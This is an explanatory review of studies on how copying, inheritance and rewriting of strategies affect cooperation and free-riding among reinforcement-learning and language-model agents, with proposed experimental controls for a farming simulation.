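*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, from October 2026, gives a detailed account of how selfish learners can reach cooperation without copying. Its agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating costs c and gives the other player b. Each agent has a probability p of cooperating after its partner cooperates, called reciprocity, and a probability q of cooperating after its partner defects, called forgiveness. If an agent cooperates one unit more, its partner responds with p − q more, where p and q are the partner's. The extra cooperation therefore pays when

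b(p − q) > c.

With b = 1 and c = 0.5, it gains 0.3 against a partner whose p − q is 0.8 and loses 0.2 against one whose p − q is 0.3.

In the main simulations, 2,500 agents started with random strategies and repeatedly adjusted them in the direction that most increased their average payoff against everyone. At first, cooperation did not raise payoffs against such a mixed population, so both reciprocity and forgiveness fell. When all agents had a learning rate of 0.2, they lost too much reciprocity and ended up always defecting, with payoffs near zero.

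When learning rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, the fast learners soon stopped forgiving, while some slow learners had barely changed. Once most of the population defects, forgiveness falls much faster than reciprocity, so these slow learners became unforgiving but still returned cooperation. This made it worthwhile for others to cooperate with them. The population then approached generous tit-for-tat, which almost always returns cooperation and here forgives about half of all defections. The population's average payoff was close to the 0.5 that full cooperation would give.

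The researchers also tested whether cooperation would recover after they moved random fractions of the population away from generous tit-for-tat, running 500 simulations for each type of population. Full reciprocity always returned when learning rates varied and never did when they were equal.

The paper cites earlier models of success-based imitation, in which agents copy one of three strategies: always defect, tit-for-tat or always cooperate. With rare mutations, these populations cycle between cooperation and defection. But comparing them with the gradient learners does not isolate the effect of copying, because the imitators had three fixed strategies while the gradient learners could make small adjustments. Unequal learning rates are not essential for cooperation, since equally fast learners reached a similar cooperative outcome with a little random noise in their updates.

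The result does suggest how copying could do harm. Early on, the least cooperative agents earn the most, so copying them would overwrite the slow learners that the recovery depends on. Population-based training could make this worse because it copies learning rates along with weights, which would tend to make agents learn at similar speeds.

### Being copied as a reason to cooperate

An agent has a stronger incentive to contribute if it expects others to copy it than if it takes their behaviour as given. In the five-player game, suppose each of the other four matches a player's contribution with probability m. Contributing then changes the player's payoff by 2.4m − 0.4, which is positive when m exceeds 1/6. This is the same threshold as for assortment, because in both cases a contributor has more contributing partners than a free-rider does.

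The others have to match a contribution soon enough for the learner to take their response into account. If all four match it after d rounds, the contribution's discounted value is 2.4γ^d − 0.4. A learner with a discount factor of 0.9 gains only if they respond within about 17 rounds, while one with 0.99 can wait about 178. A response that comes after the episode has ended does not count towards the learner's return.

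Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put this incentive into practice by training one "innovator" with four "imitators". The innovator learned only from its own game reward. Each imitator also lost reward in proportion to

(N_imitator − N_innovator)²,

where N scores how much an agent has recently helped others. If the innovator's score was 5 and an imitator's was 2, the penalty was 9 before scaling. The imitators were therefore copying a level of cooperativeness, not a set of weights.

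In Cleanup, the score counted how often an agent had recently removed waste. In Harvest, it was higher for agents that picked apples with many other apples nearby, since those grow back faster. Another version replaced the hand-written score with a "niceness network", which estimated how much the innovator's actions raised the imitator's future reward.

Agents in both versions cleaned much more and earned a much higher total reward in Cleanup than five selfish learners. The innovator led regular trips to clean waste, and several imitators joined in. A separate model trained to predict agents' actions gave a rough measure of influence. With the hand-written score, the innovator's influence on imitators was 0.97, compared with 0.30 in the other direction and 0.27 between selfish agents. With the niceness network, it was only 0.35, compared with 0.21 in the other direction.

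When all agents in Harvest were selfish, they picked apples on average one tenth of the way through the episode, compared with one half if picking were perfectly even. Groups with imitators picked more sustainably and earned more after an initial period of overharvesting. In Coins, a two-player game in which taking the other player's coin earns a reward of 1 but reduces the other player's reward by 2, imitators also improved the outcome but did not produce full cooperation.

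Eccles and colleagues then removed the imitators. They took an innovator that had learned to clean in Cleanup, put several copies of it together and let them continue learning. Cleaning and total reward quickly fell as the copies became more selfish. This is close to a direct test of cloning a cooperative policy, and it shows that the copies can drift away from cooperation in a system with neural networks. The original had learned to clean because the imitators responded to it, and its copies no longer had that incentive.

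Imitators that only tried to reproduce the innovator's policy did no better than selfish agents. Policy imitation builds up over many episodes, so it gives the innovator no feedback on what it has just done. This result suggests that the prospect of being copied may not encourage cooperation when weights are copied between episodes.

Under success-based copying, free-riders don't copy a lone contributor, because it earns less than they do, but contributors copy a lone free-rider until everyone's payoff falls to 0. A patient learner may therefore keep contributing when everyone else does, but it gains nothing by being the first to contribute.

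*Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration* (Hou, She and colleagues, 2025) studies an incentive that depends on an agent's patience. Agents play with k neighbours on a network, and one random agent at a time reconsiders its behaviour. It may copy a neighbour, with only a slight preference for successful ones. Otherwise it switches between cooperation and defection, tries the new behaviour for μ steps, and keeps it only if it earns more than before. During the trial, its neighbours can copy it.

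After a short trial, the agent has mostly seen cooperation's immediate reduction in its own payoff, so it tends to choose defection. After a long trial, neighbours may have copied its cooperation and started helping it, or copied its defection and stopped helping it. In a population of 1,000, for example, a given neighbour has a 1% chance of reconsidering during a 10-step trial and a 39% chance during a 500-step trial. Longer trials made cooperation easier to sustain, particularly when agents judged each trial by its later payoffs.

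Even so, individual learning at best brought the required benefit-to-cost ratio close to k, the level needed when agents only copy, unless agents experimented less the more they earned. In that case the ratio fell below k, and with four neighbours and trials of 500 steps it fell below 2. Cooperators who earned well kept cooperating, while agents surrounded by defectors continued to try alternatives. This suggests reducing exploration for agents that are doing well, although free-riders in a cooperative group also do well and so would be slow to change too.

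### When everyone copies and nobody explores

Copying can itself be a form of free-riding when discovery takes effort, because copiers use information that explorers worked to find. In 1988 Alan Rogers described a consequence now called Rogers' paradox, in which copying spreads through a population because it is easier than exploring, but doesn't make the population's members better off on average.

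For example, suppose the right behaviour is worth 10 per round. Explorers always find it but pay 5 for the search, so they earn 5. Copiers pay nothing and adopt the behaviour of a random agent from the previous round. In each round there is a 10% chance that the environment changes and makes every earlier behaviour worthless. If explorers make up a share x of the population, a copier's chance s of having the right behaviour satisfies

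s = 0.9[x + (1 − x)s].

| Share of explorers | Explorer earns | Copier earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | – | 5.0 |
| 40% | 5 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| 11% | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 5 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

A single copier among explorers would earn 9, so copying spreads. At first, this raises average earnings, because fewer agents give up earnings to search. But as explorers become rarer, more copiers pick up outdated behaviour from other copiers. If the more successful way of learning keeps spreading, the population settles at 11% explorers, where everyone earns 5, the same as they would if nobody could copy.

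*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) reproduced the paradox with 1,000 simulated agents over 200,000 steps. The population's long-run level of adaptation was 0.58 whether or not agents could copy. Adding an AI system that took on the population's average behaviour, and that any agent could copy without penalty, did not change this level. A central policy built from all agents' experience could have the same weakness if agents relied on it instead of exploring.

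The paradox depends on selection acting on exploration. A designer can avoid this by deciding which agents explore, an approach that *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) considers. In the example, fixing the share of explorers at 40% would keep the average at 6.7. The explorers would still earn less than the copiers, so a rule that replaced low earners would have to exempt them.

Another reply, which Collins and colleagues trace to work from 2007, is critical social learning, where agents copy or explore depending on which they expect to give the higher payoff. In a simple version, every agent copies first and explores only if the copied behaviour fails. Copying works 90% of the time, and agents lose 5 from their payoff by searching in the other 10%, so they earn 9.5 on average if detecting failure doesn't reduce their payoff.

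Reinforcement learners that copy a policy and then train it further do something similar. The remedy works because the right behaviour benefits the agent using it. But in the public goods game, an agent that checks a contributor's policy against its own payoff finds that free-riding earns 0.4 more. So although individual learning keeps copied discoveries up to date, it can also lead agents that copied a contributor to stop contributing.

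*From information free-riding to information sharing* (Mesoudi, Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem to knowledge that accumulates and that innovators can keep secret. Innovators who share their discoveries outcompete pure copiers if the reward for sharing exceeds the cost of innovating. The value of the discovery does not affect this comparison, since both types receive it. Innovators who keep a discovery secret are the only ones who benefit from it, so secrecy becomes more attractive as knowledge accumulates and new discoveries become more valuable. Designers who control access to agents' policies can prevent secrecy, but they may still have to reward agents for discoveries that others use.

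Mesoudi and colleagues tested three mechanisms that could provide such a reward. When agents used reputation to choose whom to teach, sharing spread more easily if everyone knew each agent's reputation and if inventors got more credit than agents who passed inventions on. Competition between groups also favoured sharing, but only if groups punished members who did not share, and it worked poorly when agents often moved between groups.

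The remaining mechanism was inheritance. When innovators shared only with their offspring, innovation took over under conditions that had otherwise favoured pure copiers, because offspring inherited both their parent's knowledge and its tendency to innovate. Policy inheritance could likewise pass on an agent's discoveries together with its tendency to explore. But when sharing was limited to offspring, knowledge accumulated far more slowly than when everyone could learn from everyone, and even a small rate of copying errors slowed it severely. Copying network weights exactly would avoid these errors, but each new agent would still start with only one parent's discoveries.

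## Copying prompts and strategies among language-model agents

Language-model agents can inherit a policy without anyone copying or training a network. They can all use one model with fixed weights and differ only in the text the model reads before it acts. This text may be a system prompt of standing instructions or a strategy the agent wrote earlier. A designer copies a successful agent by giving its text to another agent.

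The same prompt can produce different behaviour in different models. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for a public goods game, giving each the same instructions, such as to be "altruistic" or "prosocial". When tested against every possible sequence of moves by three other players, the strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 68% of the time and those from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 39%. Copying a contributor's prompt to another model may therefore not produce another contributor.

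Copies of a text also tend to differ from the original, because designers usually have a language model rewrite each one to create variety. An early example is the simulation in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (Suzuki and Arita, 2023). Each of its 30 agents had a personality description of about a dozen words, which a Llama 2 model turned into moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents with higher payoffs had more offspring, and in 5% of births the model rephrased the description to be slightly more cooperative or more selfish. In one run of 1,000 generations, the share of cooperative moves stayed near 20% for a long time, rose above 70% and then fell to about 10%. Agents with "thrill-seeker" in their description, the word associated with the highest payoffs, exploited a cooperating partner in about 71% of rounds, so free-riding can spread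 through text as well as through weights. In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024), which also evolved short personality descriptions, the outcome depended on the population's initial descriptions.

### When the rewriting is biased

A model that rewrites strategies may make them more or less generous on average. Suppose copying favours free-riders by 0.4, as in the five-player game, but rewriting turns 10% of free-riding strategies into contributing ones per time unit and never the reverse. The calculation is the same as for contributors that unlearn their behaviour, with the roles reversed. Contributors rise from almost nothing to 25% of the population, even though copying favours free-riders. If rewriting converts 40% or more per time unit, everyone ends up contributing. Someone who saw only the rise in contributors could easily attribute it to the copying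 of successful agents.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure such biases. They passed texts through chains of 50 rewrites with no selection, scored each text for properties such as positivity, and fitted the line final score = I + s × initial score. If s is between −1 and 1, further chains would move any text towards a score of I/(1 − s). For example, with I = 0.3 and s = 0.5, a text that starts at −0.4 reaches 0.1 after one chain and 0.35 after two, and approaches 0.6. The pull towards this score was stronger when the instructions left the model more freedom, such as when it was asked to continue a text rather than rephrase it. The models in this study are now old, but the method would work for any trait that a designer can score, such as the share of its resources that an agent gives away under a given strategy.

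Rewriting can also limit the variety available to selection. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had models rewrite small programs that steer an agent around a grid. Each chain had 300 steps and kept every valid rewrite. In 87% of 150 chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different program structures, whereas a standard algorithm that made random edits produced about 143 per chain. Small differences in wording had large effects. The instruction "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to 140 structures on average, and "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to 1.7. The choice of model also mattered, although that comparison used only one chain per instruction. Gurkan and colleagues recommend running the rewriting step without selection before relying on it. This check would also suit prompts in ordinary language,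 though they may behave differently from programs.

### Inherited strategies in the donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether cooperation would spread when new agents could read the strategies of successful ones. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, each started with 10 units of a resource. In every round they formed pairs, and one agent in each pair, the donor, decided how much to give the other, who received twice that amount. Agents alternated between donor and recipient for 12 rounds and never met the same partner twice. They finish with 10 units each if nobody gives anything, and with an average of 30,720 if every donor gives everything.

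Donors could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, what that agent's partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. An agent can benefit from giving more if donors respond to this record. Suppose an agent with 100 units gives 50 instead of 20, then becomes a recipient in the next round. If its donor also has 100 units and gives the same percentage that the agent gave, the agent receives 100 units instead of 40 and is 30 better off overall. If donors ignore the record, the agent loses the extra 30 units it gave.

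After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents replaced the others, and each received the survivors' strategies and scores with the instruction "Modify this advice to create your own strategy." A new agent could combine ideas from several survivors. To prevent luck in the final round from deciding who survived, each generation played the game twice, so that every agent was a recipient in the final round of one game. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

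| Model | Cooperation over ten generations | Change in average donation per generation, best run | Encounters with punishment, when allowed | Effect of allowing punishment on resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose in three of five runs | +4.35% | 0.06% | Increase |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No reliable rise; several runs rose and then collapsed | +1.23% | 14.29% | Large decrease |
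| GPT-4o | Fell in all five runs, from an already low level | −1.65% | 1.65% | Little change |

One Claude strategy from the first generation opened by donating 40%, and one from the tenth opened with 62% and had detailed rules for rewarding and punishing others. The corresponding GPT-4o strategies opened with 20% and 6%.

The three Claude runs in which cooperation grew had average first-generation donations of 50%, 53% and 54%, and the two in which it failed had 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a minimum level of initial cooperation. This would resemble the repeated five-player game, where the conditional policy spread only from a large enough starting share. But even if starting levels made no difference, the three successful runs would have the three highest levels by chance one time in ten.

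Cooperation also depended on how far back the record of past donations went. An agent that gives little to a stingy recipient looks stingy itself unless the next donor can see the reason. When the record covered only one step, cooperation grew less with Claude and not at all with Gemini.

In a second version, donors could also punish recipients by spending some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents punished in about one encounter in seven, and the group lost three units for every unit they spent. Claude agents finished richer when punishment was available, although they punished in only about one encounter in 1,700. Punishment this rare can't have eliminated many free-riders directly. The possibility of punishment may have changed the strategies that agents wrote, or the improvement may partly reflect the large differences between runs.

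It is also unclear how much of the growth in cooperation came from selection. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. A bias in how each model rewrites strategies could produce this pattern, but Vallinder and Hughes did not test for one. The agents also knew the rules and their goal, so a new agent could have worked out a better strategy instead of inheriting one.

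### Studies with newer models

Studies from 2026 have tested newer models, but in these studies a general attitude or a choice of model spreads, rather than a text that changes with each copy.

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, write strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, 25 for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. Populations of 12 agents then copied attitudes according to payoff until only one attitude was left. When the attitudes started out equally common, the cooperative one won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompting style. In all 12, the aggressive one won less than a third of the time, the rate expected by chance, but its win rate rose in every combination when 10% of moves were flipped at random.

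GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, whereas GPT-4o had come last in the donor game. Zúñiga Bolívar takes this as a sign that cooperativeness can change between model generations, but the difference probably has more to do with the game than with the model's age. An earlier study with the same prisoner's dilemma found GPT-4o cooperative. With the basic prompt, the cooperative attitude won 53% of runs for both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini.

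The study by Willis and colleagues is closer to the free-riding problem, and it found a large effect of group size. The researchers simulated 512 users of AI assistants, each with one of three models and either a "collective" or a "selfish" instruction. Users compared payoffs with a random peer under the Fermi rule and could copy the peer's model and instruction. If they did, their assistant switched to a new strategy written by that model for that instruction. Welfare in the table runs from 0% for the worst possible group total to 100% for the best.

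| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Shared resource that regrows | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |
| Disaster prevented if half contribute | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to the higher chance that all members are collective users, who then do well and attract imitators. In the public goods game, however, the multiplier was 2 at both group sizes, so the gain from free-riding was almost twice as large in the larger groups. The comparison does not separate the effect of this larger gain from the effect of how users were grouped.

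Copying successful agents can either raise or lower cooperation, depending on the rules of the game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how six models did against one another in four social dilemmas, then used replicator dynamics to calculate what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, the average payoff in one-shot games fell from 0.07 to 0.02, because the few cooperative agents, mostly running on GPT-4o, earned less and became rarer. When the same players met repeatedly, the average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99. It also rose to about 1 when players could hand their decision to a mediator or sign contracts that paid others for cooperating.

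Reputation, on which cooperation in the donor game depends, worked much less well. When partners changed every round and agents could see a partner's past moves, the average payoff was 0.32. It fell to 0.23 when agents could also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, although the longer record had helped in the donor game. The models also cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no history. The models had no inherited strategies, so it is still unclear whether several generations of copying would teach newer models to use reputations better.

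### Selection in a simulated market

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, measured the effects of selection and rewriting separately. Agents solved arithmetic problems alone, and no agent's answer affected another's pay, so the experiment was not a social dilemma and offered no opportunity to free-ride. It tests whether copying successful agents' prompts can change a population's behaviour when the agents don't know what the market rewards.

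Each condition had ten runs, each with 20 agents and 25 rounds. All agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. They started with a balance of 1,000 and earned 100 for any answer. In the accuracy condition, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token condition, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 for each token, or piece of text, they produced. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market, and a new one replaced it, using a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents had no memory and received no feedback, and the model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the payment rule either.

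The neutral condition had no payments. Two random agents left in each round, and the prompts for their replacements came from random parents. Any consistent change would therefore reflect how the model tends to rewrite prompts.

| | Accuracy rewarded | Tokens charged for | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
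| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Final agents from the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The rise in the neutral condition was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it was about half as large as the rise in the accuracy condition, so rewriting may have caused part of the rise there. The neutral result could also overstate the bias from rewriting, because the neutral condition replaced agents, and therefore rewrote prompts, almost three times as often. Final accuracy was still significantly higher in the accuracy condition than in the neutral one, but token use was not.

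The evidence for selection is clearest in the token condition. Agents were replaced about as often as in the neutral condition, but accuracy fell in the token condition and rose in the neutral one. The market charged for written working, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 needs to multiply five-digit numbers reliably, though it did not reward wrong answers directly. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. Prompts in the token condition came to include phrases such as "You are a silent calculator", which saved tokens but made the answers worse. Copying a successful prompt also copies effects that did not contribute to its success.

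In eight of the ten token runs, but in none of the neutral runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder. The payment rule may explain the difference. An agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer, and a typical founder used about 309, so it lost 209 per round and went bankrupt in the fifth. A founder whose prompt happened to discourage written working lasted longer and ranked among the five most profitable agents, as did many of its descendants. Once all of the top five came from the same founder, every new agent did too, and the other lineages could only shrink.

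In the accuracy condition, an agent broke even at 80% correct answers. Several lineages reached that level, fewer agents went bankrupt, and about five lineages survived. Some loss of lineages is normal even without selection; in the neutral runs, the number fell from 20 to fewer than seven.

Agents with a common founder don't have identical prompts, because the model rewrites every copy. But their prompts may all lack something that other lineages had. If the token market began to fine agents for wrong answers, a population that had stopped showing its working would need to start again, and only rewriting could bring the habit back. The neutral runs suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.6 might restore it, since its rewrites tended to make prompts more elaborate. A population that had lost its conditional cooperators could not rely on rewriting to bring them back unless the model's rewrites happened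 to favour them.

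## Checking whether copying caused the cooperation

Hamon and colleagues conclude from their farming simulation that free-riders cause farming to fail in groups of more than about five agents, and that cloning restores it by spreading successful policies. Both conclusions may be right, but the published comparison only switches cloning on or off. Switching it on changes whose policies survive, but it also changes how many agents work the land and what newcomers know.

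### Was free-riding the original problem?

Checking for free-riding requires measuring both what each agent contributes and what it earns, because an agent that waters little but also harvests little is not free-riding. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) likewise defines free-riding by both effort and utility.

For watering, weeding and foraging, Hamon and colleagues report the highest value among the agents. If even the most active agent hardly waters, no agent is living off another's watering at that point. Free-riders may have ruined farming earlier, or the agents may never have learned to farm. A record of watering over the whole run would help distinguish these explanations, since a rise followed by a fall suggests free-riding. If watering never rises, the result is harder to interpret, because others may eat an agent's first crops before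 it learns that watering is worthwhile.

Crowding could also stop a large group from farming, for example if agents pick plants before the plants can spread seeds. Another possible cause is poor credit assignment, where agents fail to work out which earlier actions led to a reward.

*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, first posted in 2025 and published in 2026) describes a task in which agents fail to help each other although they have no incentive to free-ride. Two agents share a small grid with two locked doors and one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 if both doors open. For that to happen, the first agent to use the key has to drop it for the other, and it loses nothing by doing so. The other agent can't tell that anyone left the key for it.

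With all nine learning algorithms that Malenfant and Richards tested, agents opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. With two of the algorithms, agents learned to open their own doors but almost never dropped the key. Dropping it would have raised their own rewards, though an observer might have called them selfish for keeping it. Showing agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help. When agents could also see their own last action, those using a plain policy-gradient method did much better than random, but those using other methods still failed.

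One of the methods that failed was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can change a policy. The farming agents also learn with PPO, but they have a longer record of their own actions. They learn to farm when in small groups, so PPO can handle the delayed benefit of watering when few others are acting. It may not work as well when ten or twenty agents affect the same fields.

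Counting contributions can also mislead. Several algorithms in the key task produced agents that never dropped the key, but those agents may never have picked it up. Malenfant and Richards therefore also examined how often agents dropped the key once they had it. The equivalent in the farming simulation is to record how often an agent picks up water and how often it then uses it on a crop.

A designer can separate the possible causes by starting with agents that have already learned to farm in a small group:

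1. Put ten of these farmers on the map and switch off training. If the harvest per agent is poor, crowding may explain the failure. Repeating the test on a larger map would show whether space is the problem or the farmers simply cope badly with an unfamiliar crowd.
2. Replace one farmer with an agent that eats crops but never waters or weeds. If it earns more than the farmer it replaced and the others earn less, agents have a reason to free-ride. If it earns less, farming pays, and the original group failed to discover it or to learn its value.
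3. Restore the tenth farmer and switch training back on. If farming pays and lasts, the original problem was probably discovery. If farming pays but still fades, credit assignment is the more likely cause.

The second step is worth repeating with different numbers of farmers. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this for nine games in *SocialJax* and plotted the results as Schelling diagrams, which show the reward one more agent would get by cooperating or defecting, given how many others cooperate. In their version of Cleanup, apples grew only if at least three agents cooperated, so free-riding was worthwhile only when enough others were cleaning.

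Another test is to also give each agent part of what the others earn, which makes free-riding less attractive without changing the environment. In Cleanup, Guo and colleagues measured returns of 0 when agents received only their own rewards, 1,780 when they valued others' rewards half as much as their own, and 970 when they valued all rewards equally. The rise from 0 suggests that the agents had a conflict of interest. Guo and colleagues suggest that full sharing did worse than partial sharing because agents could no longer tell which of their actions had led to a reward. A designer who tried only full sharing and saw little improvement could therefore wrongly rule out free-riding.

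Another result from the farming simulation is consistent with both free-riding and poor credit assignment. The limit on group size rose from about five agents to about ten when agents kept their positions between episodes instead of starting each episode in random places. An agent that stays beside its own field probably eats more of what it grows, which weakens the incentive to free-ride. It also sees the results of its own work more often, which should make credit assignment easier.

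### Other explanations for the recovery

Even if free-riding caused the original failure, copying successful farmers is only one possible explanation for the recovery. The alternatives below are inferences from the published cloning rule, not findings.

Cooperation may have developed in a small founding group before the population grew. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows that gradual growth can help without any selection. In one of its games, agents could eat private mushrooms, which rewarded only the eater, or shared mushrooms, which rewarded everyone. Five agents that trained together from the start ate almost only private mushrooms. When the researchers began with one agent and gradually added more, the agents learned to eat shared ones. Eating shared mushrooms was better even for a selfish agent, because it caused more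 of them to grow for others to eat later, so the game only looked like a social dilemma.

Gradual growth did not help in the seven-player version of Harvest, where eating less conflicts with an agent's own interest. All five runs did well with two to four players, but performance collapsed with five to seven. If the farming society has a similar conflict of interest, growth alone probably does not explain its recovery.

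The size of the founding group matters here too. In a run of the farming simulation in which agriculture did not appear, the population stayed at 15. If the successful runs also started near 15, they began well above the limit of about five, and the small-group explanation fails.

Farming might also persist once a group has established it. When Hamon and colleagues made wild plants scarce and then common again, agents that had switched to farming did not return to foraging. The mathematical model they use to explain this includes farmers and foragers but no agents that eat crops without helping to grow them, so it doesn't show that established farming can resist free-riders.

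Clones also start with a skill that untrained newcomers lack. If learning to farm is the main difficulty in a crowded environment, inheriting any farmer's policy would help, whether or not that farmer was unusually successful. Willis and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation in two real dilemmas, Harvest and Cleanup. They first trained agents alone, so that each knew how its environment worked, and then put seven together. Without shared rewards, the agents did not settle on cooperation in either game.

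Alternatively, the fixed reward threshold may protect farmers from competition, as a low threshold can in the five-player game. Hamon and colleagues write that free-riders and farmers have equal opportunities to be cloned. If both types do reproduce equally often, copying does little harm, but something else must explain why agents farm.

The cap of 32 agents could protect farmers further, because it only blocks births. If few agents die, copying almost stops, and the population becomes a fixed group of 32 independent learners. Without cloning, groups of this size did not farm, yet the domesticated plant became more abundant after the population reached the cap. Either enough agents died for copying to continue, or the agents kept farming without copying.

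Finally, cloning may select for farming, as Hamon and colleagues propose. This would require farmers to reproduce more often or die less often than free-riders. They might if they eat most of the crops they grow. They are less likely to gain this advantage by feeding relatives, because agents start each episode at random positions, so clones do not begin beside their parents.

### Controls that separate the explanations

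A good control changes only one part of the cloning process. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, did this in Polyworld, a simulated ecology of agents with evolving neural networks. They ran a simulation normally and recorded the time of every birth and death. They then ran it again from the same starting conditions, with births and deaths at the same times, but randomly chose which agents reproduced and which died.

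In ten such pairs of runs, the networks became more complex both with and without selection. Complexity rose faster with selection for about the first 4,000 of 30,000 time steps, but from about step 8,000 it was higher without selection. A researcher who saw only the normal runs could have credited selection with the whole increase. Comparing only the final values would have hidden selection's early effect.

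*An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* uses the term "neutral shadow model" for a simulation that is as close as possible to the original but has no selection. In the farming simulation, a random agent would supply the policy at each recorded birth, and a random agent would leave at each recorded death. Agents would keep learning as before. This control avoids a problem in the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, where agents were replaced more often in the neutral condition than in the accuracy condition.

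Another run can replay the same record of births and deaths but give every newcomer an untrained network, so that the population grows as before but no agent inherits anything. If farming fails in this run, the lack of inheritance may not be the cause, because newcomers can disrupt the other agents' learning. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025) reports that learning becomes less stable and performance drops when agents can enter or leave, or when tasks change, and links this to misassigned credit. A further run could use newcomers that learned to farm in a separate simulation. If farming survives with them but not with untrained newcomers, skill matters more than descent from the population's successful agents.

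To test the small-group explanation, a designer can train each of 20 agents to farm alone, then put them together and switch cloning on. These agents know how to farm but have never learned to cooperate in a small group. Starting with 20 untrained agents would be less informative, because if none of them discovers farming, there is no farming policy to copy.

The most direct test of selection is to add free-riders to a population of farmers and stop training, so that only births and deaths can change the proportion of free-riders. The free-riders could be agents that trained without the ability to water or weed. Their clones have to inherit this restriction, or they may start farming if training resumes.

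If a population of 12 farmers and 4 free-riders grows to 32 without deaths, and both types reproduce equally often, it will end with 24 farmers and 8 free-riders on average. Chance typically produces two or three more or fewer free-riders than that, so a single run that ends with 5 is weak evidence of selection against them. Repeating the test with training switched on shows whether farmers stop working or free-riders start working.

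A designer can also replace the fixed threshold with a comparison rule. At each recorded birth, the simulation picks two agents at random and clones the one with the higher reward. If free-riders spread under this rule but not under the original one, the threshold was protecting farmers. If farmers spread, they earn more than free-riders, and selection can favour farming.

| Control | Small founding group | Inherited skill | Protection by threshold and cap | Selection for farming |
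|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same growth, untrained newcomers | Farming survives | Farming fails | No clear prediction | Farming fails |
| Neutral copying | Farming survives | Farming survives | Farming survives | Farming weakens |
| 20 agents that each learned alone, cloning on | Farming fails | Farming survives | No clear prediction | Farming survives |
| Added free-riders, training off | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Their share hardly changes | Their share falls |
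| Comparison rule instead of threshold | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Free-riders spread | Farmers spread |

More than one explanation may be true. For example, inherited skill could help agents start farming, while the threshold keeps free-riders from displacing them. In that case farming would survive neutral copying, fail with untrained newcomers, and decline under a comparison rule.

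### Measuring the result

Clones are not independent samples. If ten runs each end with 32 agents, and the correlation between the contributions of agents in the same run is 0.9, the 320 agents provide about as much information as 11 independent ones (320/(1 + 31 × 0.9)). The analysis should therefore reduce each run to one value, such as the average amount of watering per agent, and compare runs. With five pairs of runs, each with one run that uses cloning and one that doesn't, the same condition would have the higher value in every pair about 6% of the time even if cloning made no difference. With ten pairs, this would happen 0.2% of the time.

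The highest contribution by any agent is a poor measure of cooperation, because it is the same whether one agent works hard or all 32 do. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, used a better one when they tested language models in a version of Cleanup. If sᵢ is agent i's share of all the cleaning, the effective number of cleaners is

1 / Σᵢ sᵢ².

This measure equals 5 when five agents each do 20% of the work, and 2.5 when one does 60% and the others do 10% each. In teams of five agents running the same model, it fell over repeated trials for nearly every model. If a few agents do most of the cleaning but total cleaning stays high, the agents may have specialised. In several teams, however, total cleaning and earnings also fell, which suggests free-riding.

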